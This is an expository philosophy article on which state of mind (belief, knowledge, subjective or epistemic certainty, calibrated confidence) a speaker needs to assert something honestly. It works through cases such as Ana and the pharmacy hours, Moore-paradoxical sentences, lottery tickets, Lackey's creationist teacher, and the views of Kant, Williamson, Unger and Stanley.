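# Certainty, belief and calibrated confidence as standards for honest assertion

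## What an honesty standard for assertion is

An honesty standard for assertion is a rule about the state of mind a speaker must be in to say honestly that something is true. Few people would defend saying something one thinks is false. But a speaker can also believe something and still have doubts, or think it likely without quite believing it. Philosophers have argued over whether either of these states is enough or the speaker must be sure, and the same question arises for AI systems that answer questions in ordinary sentences.

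For example, a neighbour asks Ana whether the pharmacy is open on Sunday. Ana remembers Sunday hours on the door, but shops change their hours, so she is 80% confident that it is open. She can answer "It's open", "It's probably open" or "I don't know". Judging these answers requires defining some terms, starting with assertion.

### Assertion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. Someone who says "There is beer in the fridge" is normally making an assertion, while someone who says "Put a beer in the fridge!" is giving an order. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. A person can also assert something without words. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (Williams, 2017) gives the example of nodding when asked whether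 the trains are running.

Marsili's *The definition of assertion* gives three conditions for assertion. The speaker utters an expression with a certain content, thereby presents that content as true, and commits to it. For Marsili, a committed speaker is open to criticism if the content turns out false and must defend it if someone challenges it. The duty to defend is mainly what separates assertions from guesses. If a speaker says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara", a listener can ask what makes her think so. But if the listener asks "Do you really know that?", she can dismiss the question because she only guessed. She could not dismiss it that way if she had said flatly "Luca kissed Mara".

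Supposing is further still from asserting. A teacher who begins "Assume that creationism is true" has made no claim that could be false. An actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department is playing a character who asserts it, and does not invite the audience to believe it of the actor himself. Someone who says "It is raining" to test a microphone does not assert that it is raining either.

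Lies are assertions. Williams argues for this against those who treat lying as a kind of play-acting. If a liar had asserted nothing, he could refute the charge of lying by admitting that he was lying, because he would then have told nobody anything. A definition that counted only sincere utterances as assertions would leave no room to ask when an assertion is honest.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment, such as "probably" or "I think". A flat assertion, such as "It's open", has no hedge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, someone who moves from "It's open" to "It's probably open" normally counts as retreating to a weaker claim. The weaker claim can still be an assertion, though. For Williams, "He is, I think, a keen cyclist" is an assertion, and a theory that covers only flat assertions is incomplete.

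### Belief, credence and certainty

Outright belief is taking something to be so, rather than giving it some probability. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow may plan for rain without having a number in mind. They can also reasonably say that they believe it will rain but are not certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* uses this example to show that certainty takes more than belief.

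Credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Berlin is the capital of Germany and nothing otherwise. For a buyer with credence *c* who pays a price *x*, the expected gain is *c*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *c*)*x*, which simplifies to *c* − *x*. The price is fair when the expected gain is zero, so someone who considers $0.80 fair has a credence of 0.8. A feeling of conviction would be a poor definition of confidence, because a person can be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 while thinking about something else and feeling nothing in particular.

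Philosophers disagree about how belief and credence are related. Some identify outright belief with a high credence that falls short of 1, and others hold that believing something involves being certain of it. So we cannot tell from Ana's credence of 0.8 alone whether she believes that the pharmacy is open.

Subjective certainty is the highest degree of confidence, whatever the evidence. John can be subjectively certain that it is raining in Paris even if he has no reason to think so and the sky there is clear. A person can also be unable to give up a belief without being subjectively certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* describes a mother who cannot stop believing that her son is innocent of a murder, yet has agonizing doubts about it.

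A claim is epistemically certain for a speaker when her evidence leaves no relevant possibility that the claim is false. If Ana is buying aspirin at the pharmacy counter, it is epistemically certain for her that the pharmacy is open, unless the possibility that she is dreaming counts as relevant. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, holds that epistemic certainty varies with context in this way. A claim can also be epistemically certain for someone who doesn't feel certain of it. For example, a nervous student may have a flawless proof in front of her and still be less than sure of the theorem.

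Calibration is a match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose that over a year Ana answers fifty questions about opening hours, with 80% confidence each time. She is well calibrated at that level if about forty of her answers turn out true. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together, so a single answer cannot show whether she is well calibrated. (Scoring rules, which grade probabilities against outcomes, reward calibration among other things.) Calibration also doesn't depend on wording. Ana could be perfectly calibrated and still say "It's definitely open" all fifty times. She would then lack faithful expression, which is a match between the confidence her words convey and the confidence she has.

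### Truth, sincerity, propriety and lying

People conflate four questions about an assertion: whether it is true, whether the speaker is sincere, whether it is proper, and whether it is a lie.

Whether an assertion is true depends on the world. It is sincere if it agrees with the speaker's own state of mind, and rival honesty standards disagree about how close that agreement must be. On the plainest standard, a sincere speaker believes what she asserts. Whether an assertion is proper depends on norms of assertion, which are rules of the form "assert *p* only if condition *C* holds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true.

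A woman who has kept a cat for years tells a friend, "I have a cat at home". Unknown to her, burglars have just taken the cat. What she said is false, but she was sincere and did not lie, and most people intuitively judge that she spoke properly. Philosophers who think that proper assertions must be true have to reject that judgment, and they usually reply that she broke the rule but had a good excuse. Marsili similarly holds that a medieval person who claims that the sun moves around the earth is accountable for a false claim but should not be blamed, given the science of his day.

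An assertion can also be improper even though it is true, sincere and not a lie. For example, a traveller has a hunch that the last bus leaves at eleven, comes to believe it, and tells a stranger so without qualification. He happens to be right, but by any norm that requires evidence, he should not have said it.

Sincerity can also fail on its own, at least on some norms. A museum guide who has not made up her mind whether a painting is a Vermeer might repeat the curators' well-supported and correct verdict, "It's a Vermeer." She doesn't believe what she asserted, but her excellent evidence satisfies a norm of justification, and she has not lied in the traditional sense because she does not think the statement false.

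On the traditional definition, a person cannot lie without being insincere, because every liar disbelieves what he says. A lie can be true, however. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta thinks that his comrade Gris is with his cousins, but tells his interrogators that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Gris is in fact there, and the guards arrest him.

Some assertions pass all four tests and still mislead. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Some writers use "sincere" in a broad sense that excludes such answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* explores a sense in which any speaker who intends to mislead about the facts is insincere. In the narrower sense, Mary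 is sincere even though she is deceptive, so her answer meets any standard that requires only that an assertion fit the speaker's mind.

### Why a norm of assertion is not yet a standard of honesty

Philosophers have proposed several versions of condition *C*: that the speaker knows *p* (the knowledge norm), that *p* is true, that the speaker has justification for believing *p*, that she believes it, or that *p* is epistemically certain. Whichever is right, the norm concerns assertion as such, and other rules apply alongside it. Someone who gives away a friend's secret may satisfy the norm and still do wrong. Someone who shouts "That is your train" without knowing it, because the other person has only moments to catch it, may break the norm for a good reason.

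A speaker can break a norm of assertion without being dishonest. The traveller with the hunch was careless, but he told the stranger just what he thought. If assertions must be true, the cat owner broke the norm too, though nobody would call her dishonest. Williams makes a related complaint about how the knowledge norm applies to liars. Criticising a liar for saying what he does not know is not criticising him for trying to deceive.

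A norm of assertion yields a standard of honesty only with a further premise about what an assertion conveys about the speaker. Peter Unger and Michael Slote supplied one when they proposed that anyone who asserts *p* represents herself as knowing *p*. If they are right, a speaker who asserts *p* while aware that she doesn't know it represents herself in a way she believes is false, which does seem dishonest. A speaker who wrongly thinks she knows *p* is only mistaken. The same argument can be made with certainty or belief in place of knowledge. In each version, honesty depends on whether the speaker thinks she has the required knowledge, certainty or belief, even where the norm depends on whether she actually has it.

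### Ana's three answers

On a certainty standard, an honest speaker flatly asserts only what she is certain of. Ana's credence is 0.8, not 1, so "It's open" seems off limits. Her evidence doesn't make it certain either, since she is relying on a sign she remembers and there is a real possibility that the hours have changed. "It's probably open" seems acceptable if it is a claim about likelihood, because she may well be certain that the pharmacy is more likely to be open than shut. "I don't know" is an abstention, meaning that she declines to answer, but it is also a flat assertion about Ana herself, which she can honestly make if she is certain that she doesn't know.

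On a belief standard, much depends on whether someone who is 80% confident of a claim believes it outright. "It's open" seems honest if Ana believes that the pharmacy is open and would set off on Sunday without hesitating, but not if she only thinks it's likely to be open. The weaker answers seem honest in either case, since she can believe that the pharmacy is open while also believing that she doesn't know it.

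On a calibrated-confidence standard, Ana's words should convey how confident she is, and her confidence should match her record of being right. "It's probably open" seems to fit best. "It's open" seems to convey more than her 80% confidence, and "I don't know", though literally true, may leave the neighbour thinking that she has no idea. These verdicts depend on how listeners take the words. If they took a flat statement to convey about 80% confidence, "It's open" would fit better. Matching her record is a separate requirement. If only half of the claims Ana holds at 80% turn out true, "probably" still reports her confidence faithfully, but that confidence is badly off. It is not obvious that this is a fault in her honesty, since she hides nothing.

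### Moore-paradoxical sentences

Several arguments for one standard or another rest on Moore-paradoxical sentences, which could be true but are odd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed them, and Williams (1996), in *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion*, quotes one of his examples: "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did." This sentence is not a contradiction, because people do forget their outings. The oddity disappears in the third person ("He went to the pictures but doesn't believe that he did").

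Littlejohn, in *Moore's Paradox and Assertion*, describes three forms of the paradox. A speaker can assert *p* and deny believing it, as in the pictures example. She can assert *p* and say that she believes the opposite: "I bought the gin, but I believe that I didn't." Or she can assert *p* and deny knowing it: "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts *p* implies, without asserting it, that she believes *p*, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with what the first half implied. Littlejohn objects that this explanation needs a separate account for the second form and does not explain the third.

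Suppose that proper assertion requires some condition *C*. Then anyone who says "*p*, but *C* does not hold" admits that she should not have asserted *p*, and the sentence ought to sound wrong. Philosophers therefore put different states in place of *C* and ask how the sentence sounds. "It's open, but I don't believe that it is" sounds terrible, which is some reason to think that assertion requires belief.

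The absurdity of Moore's sentences does not conclusively show that assertion has its own rule about belief. "It is raining but I have no evidence that it is raining" sounds about as bad, and it doesn't mention any attitude of the speaker's. One explanation is that the second half removes the hearer's reason to accept the first, which defeats the general purpose of giving information. That would explain the oddity without a special rule about belief. Littlejohn adds that Moore's sentences are absurd to think as well as to say. By contrast, "Nobody is speaking now" defeats itself only when someone says it aloud, and silently believing it is not odd. The fault in Moore's sentences may therefore lie in a rule about belief that assertion merely inherits.

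In Ana's case, the sentence to test is "It's open, but I'm not certain that it is." Both halves may well be true. If defenders of a certainty standard rely on this kind of evidence, they need the sentence to sound wrong in the way Moore's sentences do. Defenders of a belief standard have to hear nothing wrong with it or explain the oddity in some other way.

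## Saying only what one believes

The belief standard holds that a speaker is honest if she says only what she believes. It is at least sixteen centuries old, and its defenders have refined it several times.

### The belief standard from Augustine to Miller

The theologian Augustine wrote in *On Lying*, around 395, that a liar has one thing in his mind and utters another. The liar has a "double heart" because he thinks of both what he takes to be true and the falsehood he puts in its place. Lying therefore depends on whether the speaker believes what he says. Sartre's prisoner lied when he said his comrade was in the cemetery, because he believed the comrade was elsewhere, even though the comrade was in fact there.

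Augustine thought that a sincere speaker could still be at fault for thinking he knows what he doesn't know, even if he turns out to be right. He called such a speaker rash rather than a liar, because the speaker has no wish to deceive. Augustine also wrote that a speaker must hold the thing in his mind in the same way that he utters it. Read strictly, this would forbid someone who has doubts from speaking as if he had none.

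In a 1791 essay that discusses the biblical story of Job, Immanuel Kant gave a reason for judging speakers by their beliefs. A speaker may be mistaken, so he cannot always stand by the truth of what he says, but he "can and must stand by the truthfulness" of it because he is immediately conscious of his own truthfulness. *Belief, Sincerity, and Certainty in Kant's "Theodicy" Essay* (Chignell, 2026) quotes the main passage.

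Job's friends insist that his sufferings must be a punishment, though they cannot name anything he has done. Job says that his conscience is clear. Kant sides with Job because Job says what he thinks, while his friends talk as if God were listening and they hoped to please him. Wood (2026), in *Theodicy and Honesty*, reads Kant's essay as a protest against a Prussian edict of 1788. The government could dismiss preachers who strayed from Lutheran doctrine, and it sent informants to listen to their sermons. According to Wood, Kant objected that this policy turned people into liars.

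Kant demanded only sincerity, which he distinguishes from candour in a footnote that the blog post *Sincerity and Kant’s Inner Religion* (2010) reproduces. Candour means telling the whole truth one knows, and Kant did not expect to find it in human beings. Sincerity means only that whatever one says, one says truthfully. Ana can therefore be sincere without telling her neighbour anything about the pharmacy.

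In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams (not the John Williams who wrote on Moore's sentences) divided truthfulness into the virtues of Sincerity, which Augustine's liar lacks, and Accuracy, which his rash speaker lacks. A sincere person says what she believes. An accurate person takes trouble to get her beliefs right, for instance by checking them and resisting wishful thinking. The traveller with a hunch about the last bus has only Sincerity, while a spy who gathers facts carefully and then lies about them has only Accuracy.

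Kent Bach and Frank Hindriks brought the same division into the debate about norms of assertion. Both treat assertion as the expression of a belief. Hindriks (2007), in *The status of the knowledge account of assertion*, connects assertion and belief through a "norm of sincerity", which requires people who are communicating cooperatively to express an attitude only if they have it. Bach likewise holds that the rule for assertion is to believe what one asserts.

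Both of them treat knowledge as a requirement on belief, which applies to assertion only indirectly. If people should believe only what they know, and assert only what they believe, then anyone who obeys both rules will assert only what they know. Someone who sincerely asserts a poorly supported belief breaks the rule about belief but not the rule about assertion.

Christian Miller's account of honesty covers more than assertion. Byerly's *Intellectual honesty and intellectual transparency* quotes Miller's definition of honesty as a disposition "to not distort the facts as the agent sees them". His considered version adds that the distortion must be intentional. In Cardiff University's *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* (2021), Miller imagines Samantha, who believes that the Earth is flat and tells a friend so. He finds no failure of honesty in this, though she may lack open-mindedness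 or wisdom. If she instead says that the Earth is round, to keep her beliefs secret, she is dishonest even though what she says is true. Similarly, a man whose cult has taught him that the world will end in ten days is honest if he says so, but dishonest if he says it will end in one day.

Miller's wording also helps with cases where a speaker's sentence differs from the message she means to convey. Mary believed what she said about Valentino's illness, but she was distorting the facts as she saw them. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker with a reputation for exaggerating who says that Lisa danced with every guy at the party, expecting the hearer to conclude that Lisa danced with many of them. She doesn't believe her own sentence, but she isn't deceiving anybody. In its strongest form, then, the belief standard counts a speaker as honest if she believes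 everything she means to convey.

### The argument from control

Kant's remark suggests an argument for this standard:

1. Whether a speaker is honest must be within her control.
2. Whether what she says is true is not within her control.
3. Whether she says what she believes is within her control.
4. So honesty consists in saying what one believes, and does not require saying what is true.

The case for requiring control is clearest when two people do the same thing with different luck. Marsili, in *Lying*, imagines Pinocchio, who owes a classmate 15 liras. He has 20 in a hidden pocket of his schoolbag but says that he doesn't have 15 on him. His twin Bucocchio tells the same story in another town, but some of his money has fallen through a hole in the pocket. If he has lost more than five liras, what he said is true.

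Marsili uses the twins to argue against the view that a liar must know that what he says is false. On that view, a hole that Bucocchio hasn't noticed would keep him from being a liar. This seems wrong, since both boys acted with the same intentions and for the same reasons. Luck seems just as irrelevant to the honesty of sincere speakers. Suppose two tourists copy down opening hours from identical signs, one of which is out of date, and each passes the hours on to a friend. It would be strange to call one tourist more honest than the other.

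Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, would say that one of them came closer to ideal honesty. He argues that honest acts aim at the truth by their nature, because someone who doesn't intend to say what is true isn't being honest. If something has an aim by its nature, the best examples of it achieve that aim. The best beliefs, for instance, are true. So ideally honest acts express truths. Dougherty accepts that the tourist with the outdated sign was "completely" honest, meaning as honest as he could be. He also points out that people value honesty because they want to learn about the world, and not just about each other's minds.

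People do want that, but it doesn't follow that truth is part of honesty. If Williams is right, hearers get truths from speakers who are accurate and sincere, and even then only with some luck. Dougherty's ideal also gives a speaker no new instruction. Graham Oppy, in *Norms of Assertion*, calls a norm internal if an attentive and intelligent person can always apply it to her own case, and external if she may be unable to. A norm of truth is external. Other people may see that one of Ana's beliefs is false, but she can't identify it as false while she still holds it, so she can't avoid asserting it for that reason. When she decides whether to say that the pharmacy is open, she will reach the same decision whether she tries to say only what is true or only what she believes.

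Speakers do have some control over whether what they say is true, though. Ana can't make the pharmacy open, but she could phone it before answering, or say something safer, such as "I remember seeing Sunday hours on the door". The argument from control is therefore a reason to excuse her for bad luck, but it leaves open whether honesty has anything to do with how much she checks and how much she claims.

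### Can people be wrong about what they believe?

Kant thought that people could not be mistaken about whether they believed what they said. He wrote that he might be wrong in believing that he was right, but about whether he really believed it or was only pretending, "I absolutely cannot be mistaken". Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, defend one version of this claim but conclude that Kant made it too broad. Kant was less confident about other kinds of self-knowledge. As Ware explains, he thought that a person could be convinced of having acted virtuously when the real motive was selfish.

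Beliefs can be hard to identify too. Imagine a manager who says women make equally good engineers and feels sure he believes it. Yet he always gives the difficult jobs to men, and he is surprised whenever a woman does well. He may believe what he says and act out of habit, he may believe the opposite, or there may be no simple fact about what he believes. If he believes the opposite, he isn't saying what he believes, and he may have no way of noticing.

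It would be harsh to call the manager dishonest for that reason alone. A defender of the belief standard can avoid this by judging speakers on what they think they believe. His mistake about his own beliefs is then like a mistake about opening hours, and he can make it honestly.

This repair risks letting people off too easily. Wood warns that anyone who makes himself the sole and infallible judge of what he sincerely thinks can become immune to all criticism. Kant guarded against this by requiring people to look into themselves. Chignell notes that Kant's main target was someone who professes a belief "without perhaps casting even a single glimpse into himself", and Kant says that such a person lies.

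If someone asks Ana whether she believes that the pharmacy is open, she will think about the pharmacy, not observe her own behaviour as she might observe another person's. Marcus and Schwenkler argue in *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge* that honest assertion depends on knowing one's beliefs in this direct way. An honest speaker has to follow the rule "assert only what you believe", not just conform to it by accident. Suppose a therapist uses a man's behaviour to persuade him that he believes his brother cheated him. The man could honestly say "Apparently I believe that he cheated me". But if his brother's actions don't look like cheating to him when he thinks about them, he couldn't yet honestly say "He cheated me".

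Ana can easily tell that she thinks the pharmacy is likely to be open, but she may not be able to tell whether she believes it is open. (Some philosophers think belief requires so little confidence that she clearly does.) In borderline cases like hers, it may be less obvious to a speaker than Kant supposed whether she is saying what she believes.

Even if its premises are true, the argument from control doesn't show that belief is enough. It rules out truth as a requirement, but belief isn't the only alternative. Ana can ask herself whether she is certain at least as easily as whether she believes, and she can avoid saying "It's open" if she isn't certain. A rule of asserting only what one is subjectively certain of, or only what one thinks one knows, is therefore just as much within her control as a rule of asserting only what one believes.

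Kant may have thought honesty requires more than believing what one says. He accepted that a person's faith might contain doubts, but according to Wood he thought the person must acknowledge those doubts when professing it. Whether Ana's unspoken doubts would make "It's open" dishonest depends on what an unqualified assertion conveys about the speaker.

### Carelessness, self-deception and bullshit

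Some objections concern speakers who believe what they say and still seem to fall short of honesty. The objection about carelessness is the easiest to answer, because carelessness alone is only a lack of Accuracy. But a careless speaker can also be dishonest if he implies that he has been careful. Suppose a mechanic assumes that a customer's brakes are fine and tells her so without having looked at them. He believes what he says, but he knows she will think he has inspected them. If he means her to think so, he is distorting the facts as he sees them.

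Self-deception is a harder case for the belief standard. A father leaves his son's school reports unopened, dwells on the one good mark he has heard about, and tells his relatives that the boy is doing well. If he has come to believe this, he meets the standard. One reader of Miller's Cardiff University post objected that people who sincerely hold such beliefs are guilty of "the worst dishonesty of all", lying to themselves.

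The verdict should depend on what the father now thinks. If he still suspects that the reports are bad and pushes the suspicion aside when he speaks, he has something like Augustine's double heart and is insincere with his relatives. But if the suspicion is gone, they are hearing his real opinion, and the fault lies in how he came to hold it. He could have opened the envelopes, so the argument from control gives no reason to excuse him. Miller, in *Intellectual Honesty* (2022), treats intellectual honesty as related to moral honesty but distinct from it, and intellectual honesty seems the better name for what the father lacks. He has deceived himself and so misinformed his relatives, but he hasn't lied to them.

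Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt contrasts him with the liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it. A candidate for office might tell a meeting of farmers that the drought will end next year because they like to hear it. If he has no opinion about the drought, he fails the belief standard. But suppose he believes that it will end, and would have said so even if he didn't. Then he has said only what he believes, but he still doesn't seem honest.

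Bullshit is a failure of honesty and not just of Accuracy. For Frankfurt, a bullshitter always misrepresents what he is up to. For example, a candidate may present himself as telling farmers about the weather when he is only trying to please them. Miller also counts bullshit as a clear failure of honesty, but adds that people who believe it and repeat it can be honest.

To give this result, the belief standard needs a small change, which is that an honest speaker must be guided by her belief, so that she would not have made the assertion if she had not believed it. Marcus and Schwenkler's distinction between following a rule and conforming to it implies the same requirement, as does Dougherty's claim that an honest speaker intends to express the truth. The candidate's belief about the drought did not influence what he said.

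### Asserting what one does not believe

Jennifer Lackey's cases of "selfless assertion" raise the opposite worry, that honesty doesn't require belief at all. Her best-known example, from 2007, is Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports rather than her own faith. So she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it. Lackey thinks Stella's assertion is proper, and that what matters is whether it is reasonable to believe what one asserts.

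Stella is a harder case than the museum guide who hadn't made up her mind about the Vermeer. As a creationist, Stella thinks what she is telling the children is false, and she presumably intends them to believe it. On the traditional definition, that makes her a liar. A colleague who shared her faith and taught creationism in biology lessons would count as more honest than she is. A defender of the belief standard could accept this and call the colleague an honest but bad teacher, though it is still hard to see Stella as a liar.

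In *Against Lying*, Augustine condemned speaking truths that one doesn't believe. He was writing about the Priscillianists, a Christian sect whose members professed Catholic doctrine so that Catholics would take them for fellow believers. Stella isn't trying to deceive anyone about her convictions, and her lessons would go just as well if her pupils knew what she thought.

Kant's remarks on the clergy suggest a way to keep the belief standard. In an earlier essay, *What is Enlightenment?*, he considered a clergyman who has to teach doctrines he doesn't fully accept. As Wood explains, Kant thought the clergyman isn't lying if he speaks as the church's representative and doesn't pretend to be doing anything else. He can say "Our church teaches this" and set out the church's arguments. Stella could likewise be reporting what she believes biologists have found, even if she doesn't say "biologists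 have found that".

Moore's test gives this reading some support. "Humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd even from a teacher, while "Biologists have found that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it" makes sense. If the reading is right, Stella says nothing she disbelieves. Lackey's defenders can reply that teachers don't normally put "biologists have found" in front of every sentence, even silently, and that Stella flatly asserts the claim about humans. If they are right, belief isn't necessary for every honest assertion, because a speaker's role can make it clear that she isn't giving her personal opinion.

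On either view, it matters what Stella's listeners think she is telling them. If a friend asks her where she thinks humans came from, she can't honestly give the answer she gave in class. She would also be lying if she said yes to a pupil who asked whether she believes that answer herself.

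## The argument that assertion requires knowledge or certainty

Some philosophers think that a flat assertion conveys that the speaker knows what she says, or even that she is certain of it. On the certainty view, Ana conveys something false about herself if she tells her neighbour "It's open" when she is 80% confident that it is.

### Williamson's knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson (1996) proposed that assertion has one basic rule: assert *p* only if you know *p*. He hypothesized that this rule defines assertion, as the rules of chess define chess. A speaker can break the rule and still make an assertion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority to do so.

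Knowing something takes more than believing it. People can know only what is true, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge. So a traveller who makes a claim about the last bus on a hunch breaks the rule that people should assert only what they know, even if he believes what he says and is right.

Part of the evidence for the rule is that "It's open, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. To assert the whole sentence properly, Ana would have to know both halves. But if she knows that the pharmacy is open, the second half is false, and she can't know something false. So nobody can assert the sentence properly, although it may well be true. The rule also accounts for Moore's sentences about belief. Hinchman (2013) explains in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* that someone who doesn't believe that it's raining doesn't know that it is, so "It's raining but I don't believe it" breaks the rule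 too.

Further evidence comes from the ways people challenge assertions. If Ana says "It's open", her neighbour can ask "How do you know?", and she can't reply that she never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" denies that she had any right to say it. People also cite a lack of knowledge when they decline to answer. If someone asks Ana whether the pharmacy is open, she can say "I don't know", although the question was about the pharmacy and not about her. Williamson's rule explains this reply, because she is saying that she doesn't meet the condition for answering.

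### The lottery ticket

Williamson's remaining evidence concerns lotteries. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, imagines a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner, so the chance that a given ticket loses is 0.99999995. A ticket's owner can say "It's probably a loser", but DeRose thinks she is in no position to say simply "It's a loser" if she has only the odds to go on. His explanation is that she doesn't know the ticket is a loser.

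Low probability can't explain what is wrong with her assertion. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number, and newspapers misprint one winning number in 100,000. A reader can say "Number 4,318,207 won" with a confidence of only 0.99999. He is 200 times as likely to be wrong as the ticket owner, yet his assertion seems proper and hers doesn't. If a flat assertion required only a high enough credence, hers would be the better of the two.

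Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and one $5,000 prize, so each ticket is worth 50 cents on average. An owner who reasons "This ticket is a loser, so I'll get nothing by keeping it" will conclude that she should sell it for a penny. This is bad reasoning, plausibly because she started from something she doesn't know. A friend who was told "Your ticket is a loser" and believed it would make the same mistake, but he wouldn't if he were told "It's almost certainly a loser".

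Even some defenders of the knowledge norm distrust the evidence from lottery cases. Turri, in *The Express Knowledge Account*, leaves these cases out because he sees nothing wrong with asserting that one will lose. People do say "You're not going to win" to friends who buy tickets, and nobody takes them to have inside information. "It's a loser" sounds much worse when the listener might suppose that the speaker has seen the results. So the fault may lie partly in giving a false impression of one's evidence, not just in lacking knowledge.

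### The same evidence for certainty

For each piece of evidence that assertion requires knowledge, defenders of certainty can offer a parallel one. "It's open, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds wrong, and so does "It's open, but it's not certain that it is". If people can know things without being certain of them, a speaker could know both halves of either sentence, so the knowledge norm doesn't explain what is wrong with saying it.

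In *Knowledge and Certainty* (2008), Stanley points out that "Are you sure?" is as natural a challenge to an assertion as "How do you know?". Vollet adds that "I'm not sure" is as good a way of declining to answer as "I don't know". A certainty requirement also explains why it seems wrong to assert, from the odds alone, that a lottery ticket will lose, since it might win.

In *Knowledge, Certainty and Assertion*, Turri observes that people can ask for the time by saying "What time is it?" or "Do you know what time it is?", but not "Are you certain what time it is?". So people ask about knowledge both to request assertions and to challenge them, but ask about certainty only to challenge them. This favours knowledge over certainty as the standard for assertion, though perhaps not by much, because "Are you certain?" normally presupposes that the other person already has an answer in mind.

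Turri has also suggested that being certain is roughly knowing that one knows. Someone who asks "Are you certain?" would then be asking whether the speaker knows that she has followed the knowledge norm, and the question wouldn't show that assertion requires certainty. Vollet replies that someone who thinks assertions need only be true could likewise say that people who ask "How do you know?" are asking whether the speaker knows that she has followed the truth norm. Challenges would then be no evidence for the knowledge norm either.

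One of DeRose's observations is awkward for the certainty view. He thinks the owner of a lottery ticket can say "It's quite certain that it's a loser", even though she can't say "It's a loser". If its losing is certain, the certainty view has to explain why she can't say so flatly. A defender could answer that "quite certain" here means less than "certain". Vollet can't easily say this, because he holds that someone who says "I'm fairly certain the car is parked there" still stands by the claim. A defender might do better to say that DeRose is wrong to find the "quite certain" sentence acceptable.

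### From Unger's scepticism to Stanley's norm

Peter Unger had used the link between knowledge and certainty to reach a much more drastic conclusion. The argument of his book *Ignorance* (1975) runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who knows something is certain of it.
2. People are certain of something only if they could not be more certain of it.
3. People could be more certain of almost everything they believe.
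4. So people know almost nothing.

Unger supported the first premise with sentences such as "He really knew it, but he wasn't absolutely certain of it", which sounds inconsistent. He supported the second by comparing "certain" with "flat". Anyone who admits that a desk is flatter than a bumpy pavement is under pressure to concede that the pavement isn't really flat. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*, quotes Unger's conclusion from an earlier paper that every human being knows "at best, hardly anything to be so". Since Unger also held that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, nearly everyone who asserts anything would be misrepresenting themselves.

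Stanley rejects the first premise. He agrees that "I know that it's raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds wrong, but a similar remark about somebody else sounds fine: "John knows the answer but, being a cautious fellow, he's only somewhat certain of it." Knowledge does require truth, and there the change of person makes no difference: "John knows that Paris is in Spain" sounds as bad as "I know that Paris is in Spain". Stanley also notices that adding "In fact, it is" to "I know that it's raining" only repeats what the speaker has said, while adding "In fact, I'm certain of it" adds information.

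Unger himself had discussed a student who hesitantly tells an examiner that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. The examiner would naturally say that the student knew the answer. Unger thought this was loose talk, and that stressing the word "knows" brings out its strict meaning. Stanley replies that stress is a poor guide to meaning. A woman who learns that her friend didn't cheat her can say "I just *knew* you had cheated me!", but this doesn't show that people can know what is false.

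The oddity therefore seems to arise when speakers talk about their own lack of certainty, just as Moore's oddity does. Stanley concludes that it comes from a rule about assertion, not from the nature of knowledge. If speakers must be certain of what they assert, then someone who asserts "I know that it's raining" must be certain that she knows it, and therefore certain that it's raining. But she then denies being certain that it's raining. Asserting that John knows the answer doesn't require John to be certain of anything.

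This lets Stanley keep most of Unger's evidence without Unger's scepticism. People can know many things of which they aren't certain, but they can't properly assert them. (If certainty is as rare as Unger thought, proper assertions will be rare too, which is the main objection to Stanley's view.)

Stanley also has an argument that doesn't depend on how sentences sound. People pass on knowledge by telling each other things, but a listener's grounds are usually a little weaker than the speaker's. If the speaker only just knew what she said, the listener wouldn't come to know it. So to pass on knowledge reliably, speakers need better grounds than knowledge alone requires. That is a good reason for speakers to want a margin of safety, but requiring certainty can stop the listener from passing the knowledge on. If Ana is certain that the pharmacy is open and tells her neighbour, he may come to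 know it without being certain, and then he couldn't properly tell his wife.

### Two certainty norms

"I'm not certain that it's open" describes Ana's state of mind, while "It's not certain that it's open" describes how things stand on her evidence. Since both sound wrong after "It's open", Stanley states two rules:

- **The subjective certainty norm:** assert *p* only if you are subjectively certain that *p*.
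- **The epistemic certainty norm:** assert *p* only if *p* is epistemically certain for you.

Stanley suggests that the norm of epistemic certainty may be basic and the norm of subjective certainty may follow from it. His reason is that subjective certainty is under a speaker's rational control in a way that epistemic certainty isn't, so someone trying to assert only what is epistemically certain would do so by asserting only what she is sure of. He assumes this order for the sake of discussion but doesn't insist on it.

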